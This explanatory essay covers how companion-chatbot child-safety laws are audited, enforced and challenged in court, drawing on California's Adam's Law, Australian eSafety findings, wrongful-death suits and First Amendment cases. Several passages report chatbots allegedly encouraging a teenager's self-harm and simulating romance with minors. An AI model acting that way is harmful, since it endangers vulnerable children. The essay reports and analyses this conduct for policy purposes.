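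The auditor must report whether the operator adopted policies for obeying the act and followed them, list material deviations and document how the operator tested its protections. The act gives the auditor access to the necessary documents but doesn't require the auditor to run new test conversations. A good auditor would run some anyway, because the operator's tests may have been poor even if they were well documented.

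An auditor could reasonably certify that a crisis protocol exists, that memory between conversations is off by default, and that the operator's reported scores match its records. With enough testing, she could also certify that a particular version had no failures in 30,000 conversations of a stated kind under stated settings. She could not certify that the chatbot will never encourage self-harm, that the simulated users resembled real children, or that the next version will behave as well. A court would still have to decide whether the operator's measures were legally "reasonable".

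The act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. One version requires auditors to be independent, forbids payments that depend on the result and makes the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 would regulate auditors.

Few people will see a full audit report. The operator must send the state attorney general a summary within 30 business days. The attorney general may request the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential, but can use it for enforcement. The operator may remove trade secrets before handing it over. Parents and outside researchers get a "high-level summary" on the operator's website within 90 days. The act doesn't require that summary to include the number of test conversations or failures.

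## Enforcing the rule

Enforcing the rule requires somebody with legal standing to discover a breach, prove it, and make the company pay or change its product. A failed test or a critical audit is not enough by itself. Enforcement is harder with a chatbot than with a social network because the evidence is in a private conversation and the company may be in another country. In Australia, the online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned companion chatbot companies before the country's new codes took effect, and began enforcing the codes about two months after they started.

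### Learning of a private conversation

A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, while a harmful post on a social network may have thousands, any of whom can complain. The chatbot's reader may be a child enjoying the conversation or someone too distressed to report it, so cases often begin with somebody else, such as a journalist with a test account or a parent who finds the messages later. The Raines found their son's conversations on his phone after he died.

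Counts of user reports are weak evidence of how safe a companion app is. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the companies' own figures for July to September 2025: Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide, Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi two. Nomi's low count could mean that the app was safe or that almost nobody reported anything. The figures also count only breaches of each company's own terms of service, so a company with fewer rules can look safer. Chub AI, for example, had no self-harm breaches to confirm because its terms didn't mention self-harm.

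Adam's Law will require operators that admit children to let third parties report incidents to them directly. California's attorney general must also open a complaints channel, but not until January 2028, six months after the law's main duties begin.

eSafety already accepts complaints about its codes through an online form. However, it says in its factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes* that it targets "systemic safety failures" and not individual incidents. This is a sensible priority for a product whose replies vary at random, because a single bad reply may not show whether the safeguards are generally poor. But a family whose child had one terrible conversation may get nothing from the regulator unless the complaint points to a wider fault.

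### What the Australian notices found

A regulator can also question companies without waiting for a complaint. On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children over the previous three months. The notices concerned the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, which are not binding, so eSafety could not penalise a company for falling short of them. But companies must answer the questions, and eSafety warned that those that fail to do so can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

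eSafety published its findings in March 2026. None of the four companies had robust age checks, and they relied on app store ratings or on users to state their own age. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in prompts, and Chub AI did not look for it at all.

Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. Nomi had only seven employees, so its lack of a separate team is not surprising, and it said its staff spent some time on safety. But small companies can run services that need more supervision than their staff can provide. Character.AI reported 37 safety staff, including 16 moderators, which eSafety considered a limited number for a service of its size.

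These findings come from the companies' own answers, so they probably don't exaggerate the problems. They also don't show that these were the four worst services. eSafety said it did not choose them out of greater concern about them than about others.

Some of the companies then changed their products. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for users under 18. Nomi promised further age checks. Chai now requires a subscription, which will deter some children but does not verify users' ages.

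Chub AI blocked all Australian users. eSafety listed this among the improvements since the companies received their notices, but according to its detailed findings, the block began on 1 October, 15 days before eSafety sent them. The notice therefore cannot have caused the block, although earlier contact with eSafety or the approach of the new codes might have. Before the block, Chub AI showed Australians who searched for certain companions a message that the law restricted some content, followed by "Please use a VPN". A VPN, or virtual private network, can make a user appear to be in another country, so the company was telling users how to get around its own restriction.

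### Obtaining the logs

Companies respond to notices like these by describing their systems, but to prove what a chatbot wrote to a particular child, an investigator needs the conversation. If the family doesn't have a copy, a court can order the operator to produce one, provided it still exists.

Adam's Law requires some operators to preserve this evidence. The duty begins when an operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator must then keep the relevant records in an exportable form, and it may not delete the child's account while it holds them. But an operator that has not heard of a death may delete the records under its normal policy, and one that has heard might deny that it "knows" the conversations were the cause. A family should therefore tell the company what happened as soon as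 possible and ask it in writing to keep everything.

The transcript also doesn't show which version of the model wrote the replies, what standing instructions it had, or whether a classifier flagged the messages. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If they can prove this, it would support their argument that the company was able to recognise the danger, which the conversation alone would not establish.

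### Attributing the reply to the operator

An operator may respond that somebody else produced the harmful text. Companion services often let users create the characters, and many run on models that other companies trained. According to eSafety, two-thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial ones. All of Chub AI's came from online communities that adapt and share models, though Chub AI had adjusted 56% of them further.

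eSafety's position is that a company using somebody else's model can still filter what goes in and what comes out, and remains responsible for doing so. This is fair, because the operator chose the model and is the only party that can see both the user's account and the whole conversation. Adam's Law takes a similar approach by defining an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, whoever built the model.

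Another California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the chatbot did not cause the harm, or that it took reasonable care.

### Proving that measures were unreasonable

A transcript may be enough to prove a breach of a law that forbids a kind of reply. If the law instead requires "reasonable measures", the investigator also has to show what the operator knew and what it could have done.

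The rule is easiest to enforce when the operator has done nothing to comply. In May 2026, eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) set out two breaches by a generative AI service, both for failing to put appropriate age checks in place before users could view or generate pornography. An investigator could establish this by opening the website and seeing whether it asked for proof of age, without reading anyone's private conversations.

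A case against an operator with a weak safeguard is much harder to prove. If a company's self-harm classifier misses many users in danger, an investigator would want to know its error rate, but the company may not have one. Chub AI told eSafety that it had no error rates for any of its tools, and Nomi no longer recorded them for some of its tools. Character.AI said its methods did not produce a single error rate, but it did measure precision and recall. Without such figures, a prosecutor may struggle to prove that a safeguard doesn't work, even though an operator that has never measured it can hardly show that it does.

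The risk assessments under Adam's Law should help with enforcement. If an operator identified a danger to children and did nothing to reduce it, its own assessment would be strong evidence against it. But an operator's lawyers may encourage it to write vague assessments.

Regulators can also settle some of these arguments in advance by writing more specific rules. California's attorney general has proposed regulations on age checks under the state's social media law, and they will set the standard for chatbots when an app's age signal is unavailable. Eichen and Leong report that under the proposed text, self-declaration would not be enough, but methods such as facial age estimation and government ID would be. If the final version keeps this, a prosecutor won't have to argue whether a typed birth date was a reasonable age check.

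### From direction to penalty in Australia

If a company breaks one of Australia's codes, eSafety must order it to comply, in a document called a direction, before seeking the maximum penalty. If the company disobeys, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety can also take the milder step of issuing a warning, as it did under an earlier standard in *Formal warning* (2025), which was addressed to the provider of several generative AI services.

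This procedure gives companies a good reason to fix problems quickly, because those that obey the direction avoid the penalty. But a company can also leave children unprotected until eSafety notices, then comply and face no penalty for the earlier period.

The first action under the age-restricted codes was against a "nudify" service, which turns ordinary photographs of real people into fake sexual images. The service received nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, and its Argentina-based provider had not answered eSafety's earlier messages. eSafety (2026) announced a direction giving the provider 14 days to improve its protections, and warned that it might otherwise seek penalties or order search engines to remove links to the site. On 16 June eSafety signed another *Direction to comply* (2026) listing the same two breaches.

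eSafety withheld the providers' names in both cases. It explained in the first that it did not want to advertise the service, which is reasonable for a website that makes fake nudes. The same policy would be less suitable for a popular companion app, since parents would want to know that their child was using it.

Australia strengthened these powers in November 2026, when Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it occurs. While the bill was being debated, the lower house extended its definition of harmful conduct to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The wider definition should cover the declarations of love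 that the age-restricted codes probably miss.

The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. The Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate, secured an increase to 5% of a company's global revenue, as McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law*, reported. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the maximum as A$109 million or up to 5%. If the higher figure applies, the percentage matters only for companies with revenue above

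A$109 million ÷ 0.05 = A$2.18 billion.

The change therefore puts more pressure on companies such as Google and Meta, but it probably makes no difference to small companion-app companies, which could not pay A$109 million anyway.

Another of the Greens' amendments lets people sue companies directly for damages. This partly answers the complaint that a regulator focused on systemic failures does little for individual families. The act will replace the industry codes, so eSafety will eventually have to enforce a broad duty instead of a list of specific measures. That may make some cases harder, because it is easier to prove that a website has no age check than that its overall design was unsafe. The opposition has promised to repeal the act if it wins the 2028 election.

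### Penalties and the right to sue under Adam's Law

California's law does not require officials to warn an operator before taking action. The final text in GovBuddy allows the attorney general and certain local prosecutors to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Of these officials, only the attorney general can ask a court to order the operator to change its conduct.

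The size of a penalty will depend heavily on the word "affected", which the act does not define. Suppose that an app with 10,000 child users in California carelessly launches without a crisis protocol. If every child counts, the maximum for that violation is

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million.

If a court counts only 20 children who expressed suicidal thoughts and received no referral, the penalty is $100,000. The broader reading, which also counts children who never needed the protocol, would deter companies more effectively. It has some support in the text, because the private right to sue requires "actual harm" but the penalty clause does not. An operator would reply that the missing protocol did not affect those children.

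Families can sue for actual damages, legal costs and a court order. They must show that the violation harmed the child. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". These conditions will keep out lawsuits over trivial failures, but some parents may struggle to prove how much of a teenager's distress came from a chatbot.

California Legislature's *SB 243* is more generous in one respect, because it lets anyone injured by a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Adam's Law leaves this right in place. A user who expressed suicidal thoughts and was harmed because the operator had no crisis protocol could therefore claim at least $1,000 without proving the amount of her losses.

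| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue privately | Anyone injured by a violation | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages only |
| Civil penalties for prosecutors to seek | None in its clause on lawsuits | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation |

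Adam's Law lets private parties sue over breaches of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings, usage safeguards, notices and harmful replies. Only public prosecutors can enforce the requirements to check ages, assess risks and arrange an audit.

Families cannot sue over age checks, which could cause trouble because the rules they can enforce apply only to operators that allow children. If a 13-year-old gets past a careless age check on an app for adults, the operator could argue that it never permitted her to use the service and so owed her none of those protections. A court might reject this argument because it would reward the operator for checking badly. The legislature could have avoided the problem by letting families sue over the age check too.

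The act allows a child, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, to sue, but it does not clearly cover the parents' own loss when a child dies. Parents in the Raines' position would still need an ordinary wrongful-death claim, and the act preserves claims under other laws.

### Lawsuits over deaths

The best-known American cases so far do not depend on these new statutes. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google relied largely on product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries from defective goods. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including some against Google, which she accused of helping to build the technology. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit and similar ones brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

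The settlement had mixed results as a way of enforcing safety standards. The families presumably received compensation without the strain of a trial, and other companies learned that such suits could survive an early attempt to dismiss them. But the terms are secret, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat two months before the settlement. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, along with political pressure and questions from regulators, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

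The Raine case could produce a clearer answer. The family brings its claims about ChatGPT's design and warnings under both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof that OpenAI was careless. They are also suing under California's unfair competition law, for wrongful death, and for the harm Adam suffered before he died. Strict liability avoids much of the argument about "reasonable measures", but the parents must still prove that the product contributed to the death. OpenAI disputes this and was still defending the case in September 2026. A trial would make internal documents and expert evidence public, whereas a settlement might not.

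States can bring cases that families cannot. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer-protection law, and Florida has sued OpenAI. In a consumer-protection case, a state generally has to show that a company treated or informed customers unfairly. It does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is hard to do. The state can also seek changes that protect every user. Companies may raise free-speech defences against both states and families.

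State suits can also be very expensive for companies. According to Information Age, Meta recently agreed to pay US$18 billion (about A$25 billion) to settle claims by several states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged. That is roughly 500 times the maximum penalty for disobeying an eSafety direction. The settlement is a poor guide to what a chatbot case is worth, though, because it concerned social media and Meta is much richer than most chatbot operators.

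### Grok and the gap in British law

In January 2026, regulators in Britain and the European Union had to deal with sexualised images of real women and children that users of X had made with Grok. Many of the images appeared publicly on X, so regulators did not have to search private chats for them.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That week, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features. That law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Britain's data protection regulator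 also began to investigate whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully.

The British investigation showed that an image's legal status could depend on where Grok produced it. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023 mainly with social networks in mind, covers services on which users share content with one another, such as X, as well as search engines and services that publish pornography. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because of how the act applies to chatbots. A chatbot may fall outside the act entirely if it interacts with only one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. A companion app that encouraged a teenager's self-harm in a private conversation could meet that description.

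In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this gap by amending the Crime and Policing Bill to make all chatbot providers comply with the act's duties on illegal content. This would help with sexual images of children and encouragement of suicide, which are both crimes in Britain. It would do less about a chatbot that flirts with a 14-year-old or discusses self-harm in a harmful but lawful way. To cover those conversations, the law would also need to apply the act's separate duties to protect children.

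### Companies abroad

A regulator cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no staff or money in the regulator's country. The Argentine nudify provider had not answered eSafety's messages. In such cases, a regulator can often achieve more by approaching the businesses that connect the service to its users.

App stores are the most useful of these. In August 2025 eSafety sent a formal warning to the Portuguese company behind OmeTV, a video chat app that adults had used to groom children. It also wrote to Apple and Google about their duties under the app store code, and both removed the app from their Australian stores, according to eSafety. The same method would work for an AI companion app.

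Something similar happened to Talkie, a companion app from Subsup, a developer that eSafety says is based in Singapore. In November 2026 Talkie blocked web users in Australia and Britain, a few days after Apple removed it from the App Store, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). The pressure seems to have come at least partly from journalists at the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The app became much harder for most Australian children to use, and no court had to impose a penalty.

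This approach is less effective against services that run in a web browser. eSafety can ask search engines to remove links, but users who know the address can still visit, and those with a VPN can get around a block on their country. Services can also return. Three nudify services left Australia after eSafety's action in late 2025, then relaunched under a new owner with mandatory age checks. The action was therefore a partial success, but a less cooperative owner might have changed the name and continued as before.

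The new Australian act gives eSafety faster powers, some of which were already in force by December 2026. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can order the removal or blocking of services whose main purpose or use is making fake nudes. The law firm Lander & Rogers said the draft bill would let the regulator require app stores and search engines to remove such services, with a 24-hour deadline for removal notices. These powers work well for nudify sites, but eSafety will still need its slower general powers for most companion apps, because an app that produces erotic text or encourages self-harm is not mainly a tool for making fake nudes.

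### Models without an operator

When a person runs a downloaded model on a home computer, there may be no company that sees the conversation, keeps a log or can change the reply.

Some services that use downloadable models have an operator to which a regulator could send a notice. Chub AI, for example, ran entirely on community models but offered them through its own service. Enforcement is much harder once the model is on the user's own machine. Adam's Law applies to a person who makes a companion chatbot available in California, but a developer could argue that it published only a component and that the user added the interface and the character. A court might accept this argument for a general model, but it should be more sceptical if the developer distributed a complete program with a ready-made girlfriend character.

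Extending the duties to everyone who publishes a model would affect many researchers and businesses with no connection to companion apps, and it would not remove copies already on people's computers. Lawmakers could more reasonably focus on websites that distribute models made specifically for sexual role-play, though those sites can also move abroad.

These limits would matter more if most children used obscure services. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, compared with 0.4% for Chub AI and 0.3% for Nomi. Among the country's 2.5 million children of that age, that would be about 125,000 users of Character.AI and 10,000 of Chub AI. The Chub AI estimate is very uncertain because it is based on about eight children, and some children may not admit to using an app for adults. Even so, a regulator could probably protect many more children by supervising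 the popular services first.

Strict rules on those services might push some teenagers towards the others. The survey recorded whether children had ever used each app, so it cannot show how many moved after Character.AI closed its chats to them. eSafety could find out by repeating the survey and asking former users what they use now.

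## Defending the rule against free-speech challenges

A company facing one of these penalties can challenge the law behind it. In the United States, its best argument is usually that the law violates the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech and also limits lawsuits over speech. Companies often challenge a law before anyone is penalized. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, regularly sues before a law takes effect and asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while the case continues. A judge can grant one if the challenger seems likely to win.

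A judge would normally ask whether the chatbot's output is protected speech, then whether the law restricts it because of its content, and finally whether the state has a good enough reason for the law and has written it narrowly enough. No court appears to have applied all of these steps to a chatbot content law, including Adam's Law. The best guides so far are one lawsuit over a death and several rulings on social media.

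### Whose speech a chatbot's reply might be

FIRE bases its case on the rights of the developer who designed the chatbot and the user who prompts it. Hardly anyone argues that a language model has rights of its own.

The developer claims that a chatbot's reply carries out the developer's editorial choices, such as which sample answers to reward and what standing instructions to write. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court indicated that a social network's choices about which posts to show are protected, even when an algorithm applies them. The majority did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that a person's decision to exclude a message is still that person's expression when an algorithm simply implements it. She found it less clear that "a human being with First Amendment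 rights made an inherently expressive 'choice'" if a company lets a language model judge which posts are harmful.

Barrett wrote only for herself, and about removing posts rather than writing replies. Her reasoning could help either side in a chatbot case. It could help the state because nobody at a companion company chooses each message that a character sends to a teenager. But if the company instructed the character to be affectionate, a law against simulated romance overrides a human choice, which could help the company.

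Operators that rely on this argument may weaken their other defenses. A company that calls a reply its own expression will find it harder to tell a jury that the model acted unpredictably, and harder to use Section 230, which protects only content that somebody else provided.

Users could claim a First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's answers even if those answers have no human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The people who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no obvious ones. An adult who asks a chatbot about assisted dying could make a similar argument.

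Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take roughly this view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that AI programs "have no self to express" but would generally protect the output, mainly because of users' rights to listen and to speak. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the "no self to express" remark in its analysis of Adam's Law to support its own, narrower view, but omits their conclusion that the output should generally be protected.

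Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is communicating through a system like ChatGPT, since it can produce almost any opinion, including many that neither its makers nor its users hold. He would still give outputs some weaker protection, because people use these systems as tools for speaking and listening.

Cass Sunstein thinks an AI has no more rights than a toaster, but warns that restricting its speech may violate the rights of human beings. The committee's staff prefer his statement that an AI "operating on its own" can be stopped, but this doesn't help them much because a companion chatbot always has a user.

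Adult users probably have the strongest of these claims. If chatbot output had no free-speech protection, the government could regulate its political content as well as its safety. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gave the example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders.

### What Garcia decided

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company argued that the First Amendment barred every one of her legal theories and that the changes she wanted would violate its users' right to receive speech, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The company relied on a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed suits over media that allegedly led to a death. In 1988, for example, a California court rejected a suit against Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who had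 died by suicide after listening to his records.

Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's case on free-speech grounds in May 2025. She wrote that the court was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and the Free Speech Center notes that she added "at this stage". Courthouse News reported that she had said language models "are not speech", which is a stronger claim than the passage it quoted. Character.AI had compared its product with protected media such as video games, but in her view it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". MLex reported that she left it to the company to make that case with evidence.

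Conway also let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, which would make little sense if she had decided that the output was unprotected. She therefore let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether the output was protected speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case before an appeals court reviewed it.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling unfortunate, and FIRE filed a brief supporting an early appeal. Their criticism is partly fair, because courts often dismiss suits over speech early, since the cost of a trial can discourage people from speaking. But nobody had yet decided whether chatbot output is speech, and evidence about how the company shaped its characters would have helped to answer that question.

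In August 2026 another trial judge, on a federal court in California, went further and told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms for showing "interesting" content are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Ranking other people's posts is different from composing a reply, as a chatbot does, but states defending chatbot laws will cite the decision.

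### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

If chatbot output has at least some protection, the outcome of a challenge usually depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. A law that singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint is content-based and faces strict scrutiny, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny. It can survive if it advances an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary, as the North Dakota Legislative Council explains.

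*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how hard it can be for a law that protects children to survive strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. States had long restricted children's access to sexual material but had no similar tradition for violence, and the Court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech. California therefore had to show that the games caused harm, but its studies found only correlations and small effects. The Court also found the law too narrow, because it did not cover violent cartoons and films, and too broad, because it restricted children whose parents had no objection.

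In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to such material and that requiring proof of age is an ordinary way to keep it from them. Adults do have a right to see it, but not without proving their age, so the majority considered the burden on them incidental and applied only intermediate scrutiny. The three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny.

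Restricting speech about suicide is closer to the restriction in *Brown*. American law has no category of writing about suicide that adults may have and minors may be denied, so a 14-year-old has a right to read *Hamlet* or a memoir of depression. The incitement exception doesn't help defend the rule much. It covers speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, but suicide is generally not a crime, and it is hard to attribute intent to software.

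The Minnesota Supreme Court has ruled on a suicide law that used the same verbs as chatbot laws. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the court struck down the state's bans on "advising" and "encouraging" suicide because they covered too much speech with only a distant connection to a death. It upheld the ban on "assisting" suicide.

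That is a problem for California, because the main self-harm clause in Adam's Law forbids "encouraging" but does not mention "assisting". The decision doesn't bind California courts, and it concerned criminal punishment for messages to adults, so a civil law protecting children would have a better chance of surviving a challenge. Still, the case is another good reason to add an express ban on assisting suicide.

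### Arkansas and features that cause suicide

Of the laws that courts have reviewed, Arkansas's Act 901 is probably the closest to a chatbot rule on suicide. It barred social networks from using any design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or should have known, "causes a user to" attempt suicide, develop an eating disorder, buy a controlled substance or become addicted to the platform. Judge Timothy Brooks blocked the law in December 2025 in his *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, which quotes this text.

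Arkansas argued that it was regulating conduct rather than speech. Its examples were a new kind of "like" button, late-night notifications and an algorithm "pushing certain types of content". According to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*, Judge Brooks used the last example against the state, reasoning that a law is content-based if it lets platforms promote some types of content but not others.

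Brooks also found the law both too broad and too narrow. NetChoice had argued that a platform would have to suppress speech valuable to most people if it might harm a single user. Brooks noted that minors could still find speech promoting suicide elsewhere and would lose only the forums where they could discuss it.

This ruling matters for the duty of care in Adam's Law, which also depends on foreseeable harm. California will have a stronger case if it can point to features such as long-term memory or unlimited use, which may be risky whatever the chatbot writes, than if its only evidence of bad design is a set of bad replies. The June draft addressed part of NetChoice's objection by counting psychological harm only if it was severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", not for an unusually vulnerable user.

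A law can also be void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In April 2026 a court found that NetChoice was likely to win on this point against another Arkansas law, which banned practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). An operator could object similarly to California's clause on "encouraging reliance" for emotional support, since a kind reply might encourage reliance without anyone intending it.

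### Texas and the duty to filter

Texas's House Bill 18 required social networks to keep known minors from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, wording close to that of several chatbot laws. A trial judge blocked this requirement because it was too broad, too restrictive and too vague, and because Section 230 overrode it. In July 2026, the Fifth Circuit kept the injunction in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, relying on Section 230 alone and leaving the First Amendment question undecided. The judges reasoned that a network could comply only by monitoring and removing other people's posts.

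Judge James Ho, who dissented in part, argued that a platform's selection of posts is its own speech, so Section 230 doesn't protect that selection. The majority replied that a platform can have both a free-speech right in its selection and Section 230's protection for the posts.

This decision will help chatbot operators less than it helps social networks. Because an operator's own model writes the replies, Section 230 probably would not protect the operator even under the majority's reasoning, except perhaps where a user wrote the character's lines. If Section 230 does not apply, a court would have to decide the First Amendment question that the Fifth Circuit avoided.

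The Fifth Circuit also held that several social media users could not challenge the filtering duty. The users, including a 16-year-old student and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder, feared that networks would remove helpful posts. A YouTube executive had warned that the company might have to hide from minors everything that mentions self-harm. The judges considered this warning too speculative because it described what YouTube "may" do.

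Chatbot users would face the same obstacle, since the new laws regulate operators rather than users. They would have a stronger case with evidence that a law changed a chatbot's answers, such as a chatbot that answered a question about self-harm in June 2027 and refused to answer it in July because of Adam's Law.

### Ohio's win and the split between courts

Ohio forbids children under 16 to open accounts on certain social networks without a parent's verified consent. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law by two votes to one in June in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, called parental consent a "marginal burden" aimed precisely at children's unsupervised acceptance of the platforms' terms, the Associated Press (2026) reported. According to internetcases, the court treated the law as content-based but found that it passed strict scrutiny and was not too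 vague. Judge Alice Batchelder agreed only with the result and wrote separately, so lower courts may disagree about how much of Clay's reasoning binds them.

The Sixth Circuit would not let NetChoice assert the rights of minors, because its members' commercial interest in keeping children engaged conflicted with those children's welfare. But Conway had allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' rights. If other courts follow the Sixth Circuit, companion companies will lose their best argument in cases about children, and a teenager or a parent will have to make it instead.

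Clay Calvert thinks the Sixth Circuit got it wrong, and he calls the case an unusual setback for NetChoice in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026). Goldman reports in *Courts Enjoin Internet Censorship Laws in Louisana and Arkansas* that a Louisiana law that also required age checks and parental consent failed even intermediate scrutiny. That court found that parents already had tools to restrict their children's use, so the state could have encouraged parents to use those instead.

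California's federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit, whose recent decisions are mixed. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that a rule hiding "like" counts from minors by default was probably unconstitutional because it was content-based and California had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), in March 2026 the same court rejected a broad attack on the age-estimation rule in the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code but found that the code's ban on manipulative "dark patterns" was probably too vague. A challenge to individual clauses of Adam's Law therefore seems much more promising than an attack on the whole act.

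A case about images is the closest a court has come to ruling on what an AI system may produce. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology from 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued five days before the ban took effect. On 4 September a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day.

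### Regulating access instead of words

Supporters of regulation disagree about whether to regulate content. In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) advises states to avoid content-based rules and instead require accounts, age checks and parental controls for all chatbots. He compares a chatbot to a swimming pool, which the owner may have to fence because it attracts children. He argues that a rule that applies to every chatbot would probably be content-neutral and so would face only intermediate scrutiny.

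Thayer's advice on avoiding strict scrutiny is good, but he reads *Free Speech Coalition* rather broadly. Texas could demand proof of age because it already had the power to deny minors the sexual material its law covered. Most of what a chatbot tells a teenager is lawful for her to read. Thayer recognises that a state would need another established power, and suggests the power to protect children from unfair business practices. That might justify parental controls or limits on manipulative design, but it is a weaker basis for checking everyone's age before they can ask a question.

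He also thinks users need anonymity less with a chatbot, because no other people are there to judge them. But a user who confides suicidal thoughts may well fear that the company will tell her parents or the police.

FIRE opposes blanket age checks and time limits, as well as restrictions on chatbots' replies. Its comparison of chatbots with printing presses and search engines is persuasive when a user is looking for information, but less so when a companion chatbot pretends to love a child, which presses and search engines don't do. A court might treat some of that behaviour as product design, but it would have to separate the design from the words, which Arkansas could not do.

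### Four kinds of rule under these tests

The table assumes that courts give chatbot output at least substantial protection. If they followed Salib instead, every rule in the table would be easier to defend.

| Rule | Likely level of review | Main weakness | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic ban | Strict | Forbids helpful speech along with harmful speech | Poor |
| Promotion ban | Strict, unless it covers only unprotected speech | Unclear verbs, and evidence of harm is hard to get | Uncertain, but better for minors and for "assisting" |
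| Protocol duty | Probably lenient for a factual notice | Forces the operator to deliver a message | Good |
| Age gate | Intermediate for sexual material harmful to minors, perhaps strict for other subjects | Adults must prove their age | Good for sexual material, uncertain for the rest |

A ban on discussing suicide is the rule most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. The state might have a compelling interest in preventing deaths, but it could hardly show that it needs to forbid chatbots from explaining warning signs when narrower rules already exist. The school trial in which questions about suicide caused no apparent harm would also be evidence against the ban. Judges usually prefer to read a law in a way that avoids a constitutional problem, so they have another reason to read SB 243's clause on "suicide content" as a duty to maintain a protocol rather than a ban on the topic.

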